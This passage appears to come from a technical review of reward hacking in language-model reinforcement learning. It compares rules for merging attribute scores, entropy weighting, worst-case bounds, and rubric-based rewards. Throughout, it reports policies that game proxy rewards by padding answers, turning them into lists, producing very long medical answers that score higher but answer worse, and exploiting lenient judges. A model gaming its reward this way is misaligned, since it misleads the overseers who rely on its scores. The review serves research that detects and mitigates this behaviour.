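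The other tests mostly favor joint training. On familiar prompts, the gold reward peaked and then fell under PPO with an ordinary 2-billion-parameter reward model but kept rising with SMORM. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the ordinary one showed no clear hacking on unfamiliar prompts, so SMORM's lead there came from better responses and not from preventing a collapse. With 40,000 preference pairs, average accuracy on RewardBench was 64.2% for an ordinary model, 65.2% for an ensemble of three and 71.0% for SMORM-F. Training the preference head alongside the attribute heads also raised the attribute heads' accuracy from 66.0% to 79.9% with a 7-billion-parameter network.

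These tests are limited in two ways. The gold model was also trained on preferences, so it may share biases such as favoring longer responses. And choosing among 405 responses puts less optimization pressure on the reward than choosing among the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues used.

### Merging rules that limit compensation

If attribute scores do enter the reward, the merging rule determines how far one can make up for another. The minimum allows no compensation, because the reward rises only when the worst attribute improves. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats merging as a family of rules that includes the plain sum. For positive scores r and weights w, the reward is

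(Σ w_i r_i^p)^(1/p).

With scores of 1 and 9 and weights of one half, p = 1 gives the ordinary average, 5. Lowering p to −1 gives 1.8, and lowering it further brings the result closer to the minimum score, 1.

Taking the minimum of several rewards requires comparable scales, which are harder to arrange for different attributes than for models that predict the same thing, since a 2 for safety needn't be as good as a 2 for helpfulness. The whole training signal also comes from the lowest-scoring head, which may be the least reliable. No one seems to have tested a plain minimum across attributes directly against a gold reward. Lu and Jiang's worst-attribute rule is similar, and it protected accuracy partly by giving up conciseness.

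Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a smoother rule from a definition of the goal. They call a response good on an attribute if people would prefer it to a reference response. The derivation has three steps:

1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a response is good on attribute i is σ(r_i − ref_i), where ref_i is the reference's score.
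2. If the judgments on different attributes are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of these probabilities.
3. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(u/γ), where u is the reward and γ the penalty's weight. To favor responses in line with their probability of being good on every attribute, u has to be the logarithm of the product:

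u = Σ log σ(r_i − ref_i).

Suppose people prefer response A to the reference 90% of the time on each of two attributes, and prefer response B to the reference 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw scores of A and B have the same sum. With γ = 1, the transformed sum makes A, the balanced response, 1.8 times as likely relative to B, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 1.8 times 0.45 × 0.99.

The transformation also limits the reward for very high scores. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its relative probability by 10 with raw scores, but only by 1.01 with transformed ones. A policy so gains little from pushing a score far past the reference, where overestimates are most likely. In this respect, the reference works like a soft version of a proxy point.

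The researchers tested the rule with separate 220-million-parameter reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a response as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both attributes. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine fixed weightings at every KL divergence, with both PPO and best-of-n sampling. Its lead at low divergence probably came from more balanced responses, since there was little hacking to prevent. At high divergence, the raw sum's win rate fell and the gap grew.

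In tests with one attribute at a time, policies trained on the transformed reward were less likely to use two known shortcuts, turning answers into lists and telling users to consult a professional. In an experiment on helpfulness, both parts of the formula were necessary. Subtracting the reference alone changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made results worse. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the small ones, so it could miss errors they all share. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) proposes a transformation with a similar purpose, based on a minimum acceptable score for each attribute.

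The invented scores below, measured from the reference, compare three merging rules.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Sum | Minimum | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.63 |
| Helpful in tone but wrong | 4.0 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.72 |
| Balanced, with padding that raises both scores | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | −0.31 |
| Helpful in tone, with errors that the correctness head misses | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | −0.22 |

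The sum ranks the incorrect response above the balanced one, and the other two rules reverse this order. But all three rank the padded response above the balanced one, and all three fail when the correctness head misses the errors. Changing the merging rule stops a high score on one attribute from making up for a low score on another, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the scores themselves.

Treating all attributes alike can also favor the easiest one. Suppose a policy can either earn an easy reward every time or try for a hard one and succeed 90% of the time. Any rule that values the two successes equally gives the easy choice a higher average score, even if the hard reward matters much more. Li and colleagues, whose policy shrank its answers to nine-token guesses, prove a similar result for symmetric rules that give some credit for the easy reward alone. The log-sigmoid sum with equal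 references is such a rule, although a lower reference for the easy attribute would make its reward level off sooner. Taking the minimum avoids the problem because it gives no credit for one success without the other, but it also gives the policy no guidance until some responses achieve both.

### Giving less weight to doubtful scores

Developers could instead reduce the influence of heads that seem unreliable. In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination. For each rule they measured the entropy of the ratings, which is highest when the ratings are spread evenly over all possible values. Ratings on rules with higher entropy agreed less often with human preferences. The correlations between entropy and agreement were −0.84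 and −0.96 on the two datasets the team combined.

Their method, ENCORE, trains one head per rule and gives each head a weight proportional to

exp(−entropy / τ), with τ = 2 by default.

Given two rules with entropies of 1 and 2, ENCORE assigns them 62% and 38% of the weight. It needs no further training once the ratings exist. On the safety part of RewardBench, it reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a learned gating network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

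A rule can have high entropy and still be accurate. If its ratings spread evenly from 0 to 1 but always favor the better response, it has the highest possible entropy and makes no mistakes. The paper's theorem excludes this case by assuming that a rule with maximum entropy doesn't rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones. Evenly spread ratings also tend to vary more, so they dominate an equal-weight sum. ENCORE may help partly by correcting that imbalance, but the paper didn't compare it with simply dividing each score by its standard deviation. The main experiments didn't train a policy, so they can't show whether the favored heads resist exploitation.

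Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst error instead of estimating which score to trust. They assume only that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward on the behavior of a reference policy, such as the starting model. Training then maximizes the result under the least favorable true reward that fits this correlation. With both rewards scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's behavior, they prove that the new policy's true gain is at least

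r × E[R] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[R]²).

E[R] is the new policy's average proxy reward, and the chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far its behavior has moved. Reaching an average proxy reward of E[R] requires a divergence of at least E[R]², and the formula penalizes only movement beyond that minimum. For a correlation of 0.4 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.4 if χ² is 1, but −0.52 if χ² is 2. With the same proxy gain and χ² = 2, a correlation of 0.9 raises the guaranteed gain to 0.46.

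A second version applies more directly to combined rewards. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and it trains the policy for the worst-case weights. In simulations of traffic and of a pandemic, this version had the best worst-case results when the true reward depended only on features in the proxy. It lost its advantage when the evaluation used the true reward's own features, such as commuting time, which the traffic proxy lacked, so knowing the attributes but not their weights is useful only if the list of attributes is complete.

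The language-model test used a single proxy score from a 70-million-parameter model and a true reward from an 8-billion-parameter model, so it could only evaluate the general version of the method. A same-target ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy. The general version had a higher worst-case reward than the ensemble, but worst-case reward is what the method optimizes. The evaluation also excluded runs with behavior the reference policy never showed, where a proxy is most likely to be wrong.

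### Rubrics with dozens of criteria

Rubric rewards combine many more attributes. A rubric is a checklist of criteria for one prompt. A judge model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed rubrics averaging 26 criteria per prompt. If having many attributes were enough to prevent exploitation, such a reward should resist it.

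Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions and had three frontier models check the judge's verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On the starting model's responses, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the frontier models on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92% of both.

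Accurate verdicts didn't solve the problem either. Frontier models using the rubric preferred the responses of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model's on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78%. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics' criteria covered many topics but shared a bias toward adding material, with about 90% of the weight rewarding including something and only 9% rewarding avoiding errors or unwanted content.

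*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates the effect of the merging rule. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics with a weighted sum. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed rubrics like those in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on doctor-written criteria held out of training. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

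The team then sorted the same criteria into groups, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the response met all of its criteria. This recovered about a third of the loss, while cutting the length of answers by 42% recovered almost none of it. Grouping makes the reward for meeting one criterion depend on meeting the others. If a group has three criteria and the policy independently meets each of the other two half the time, meeting the third adds, on average, only 25% of the group's weight. If it meets each of the other two 90% of the time, meeting the third adds 81%.

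Tests on the untrained model's answers had already shown this incentive. Under the weighted sum, mentioning a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping reduced the reward for such mentions to about zero. The full method, ProRubric, also gives each group a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with it scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, compared with 26.0 for the plain sum. That is well below the untrained model's 54.1, though the untrained model's cautious answers met few of the detailed requirements.

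ProRubric depends on the judge noticing when part of a group is missing. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often miss this. In a third of the criteria that judges wrongly credited, the response had supplied only some of several required parts. A weak judge could therefore reintroduce compensation within groups.

The damage from simply summing the rewards also varied by subject. Without a rubric, two judge models preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. Both preferred the trained policies in writing and dialogue but disagreed about science.

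In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step, using the same selection for all responses to a prompt. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and a stronger Claude model for the gold score. With the full rubric, an 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half of the criteria were removed at each step. The peak changed little. On medical questions, removing 20% to 50% of the criteria matched or beat the full rubric late in training, while removing 60% did slightly worse.

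Near-duplicate criteria weakened the effect of random removal. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together improved the gold score in both subjects and at all three model sizes. A method that gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ most did worse than no intervention, perhaps because it concentrated optimization pressure on criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

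Better criteria also helped against overoptimization. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the performance of policies trained on initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair of responses, peaked early and then declined quickly. Repeatedly refining the rubrics with better and more varied responses delayed the decline until late in training.

None of these experiments varied the number of criteria while keeping their content and the judge the same, so they don't establish that longer rubrics reduce exploitation. The improvements came from changing the judge or the grouping, selection or content of the criteria.

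### How weak a head can be before it hurts

A simple model explains how a weak attribute score made Zhang and colleagues' best-of-n results worse. Suppose each score equals true quality plus an error, with an error variance of 1 for the preference model and v for the attribute model, and a correlation of ρ between the errors. Averaging the two scores gives an error variance of (1 + v + 2ρ√v)/4, so the attribute model helps only if

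v + 2ρ√v < 3.

If an attribute model and a preference model have independent errors, their equal-weight average is more accurate than the preference model alone as long as the attribute model's error variance is less than three times the preference model's. The limit drops to 1.7 times when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and at a correlation of 1 the attribute model has to be the more accurate of the two. A weak attribute model is therefore worth including at equal weight only if it makes different mistakes from the preference model. Giving it a smaller weight relaxes the limit.

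The rule for combining rewards affects how much the weakest head matters. In a weighted sum, a small weight limits the damage from a bad head, but a high score on an easy attribute can offset failure on a hard one. Taking the minimum or using ProRubric's groups prevents this, but lets one unreliable verdict decide the reward. These two methods tend to resist overoptimization when every head is accurate and the heads make different errors. When one head is poor, it is safer to give it a low weight or to use its ratings only to train the shared network, as SMORM-F does.

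Any of these arrangements can fail when the policy moves far from the training data. Scores that are accurate and independent on the starting model's responses may be neither on the responses a policy finds later, particularly when they all come from one network or one judge. In Liu and colleagues' bound, the guaranteed gain shrinks as the policy moves further than its gain in proxy reward required. With a correlation of 0.4 and a proxy gain of 1, the bound no longer guarantees any gain once χ² reaches about 1.2.
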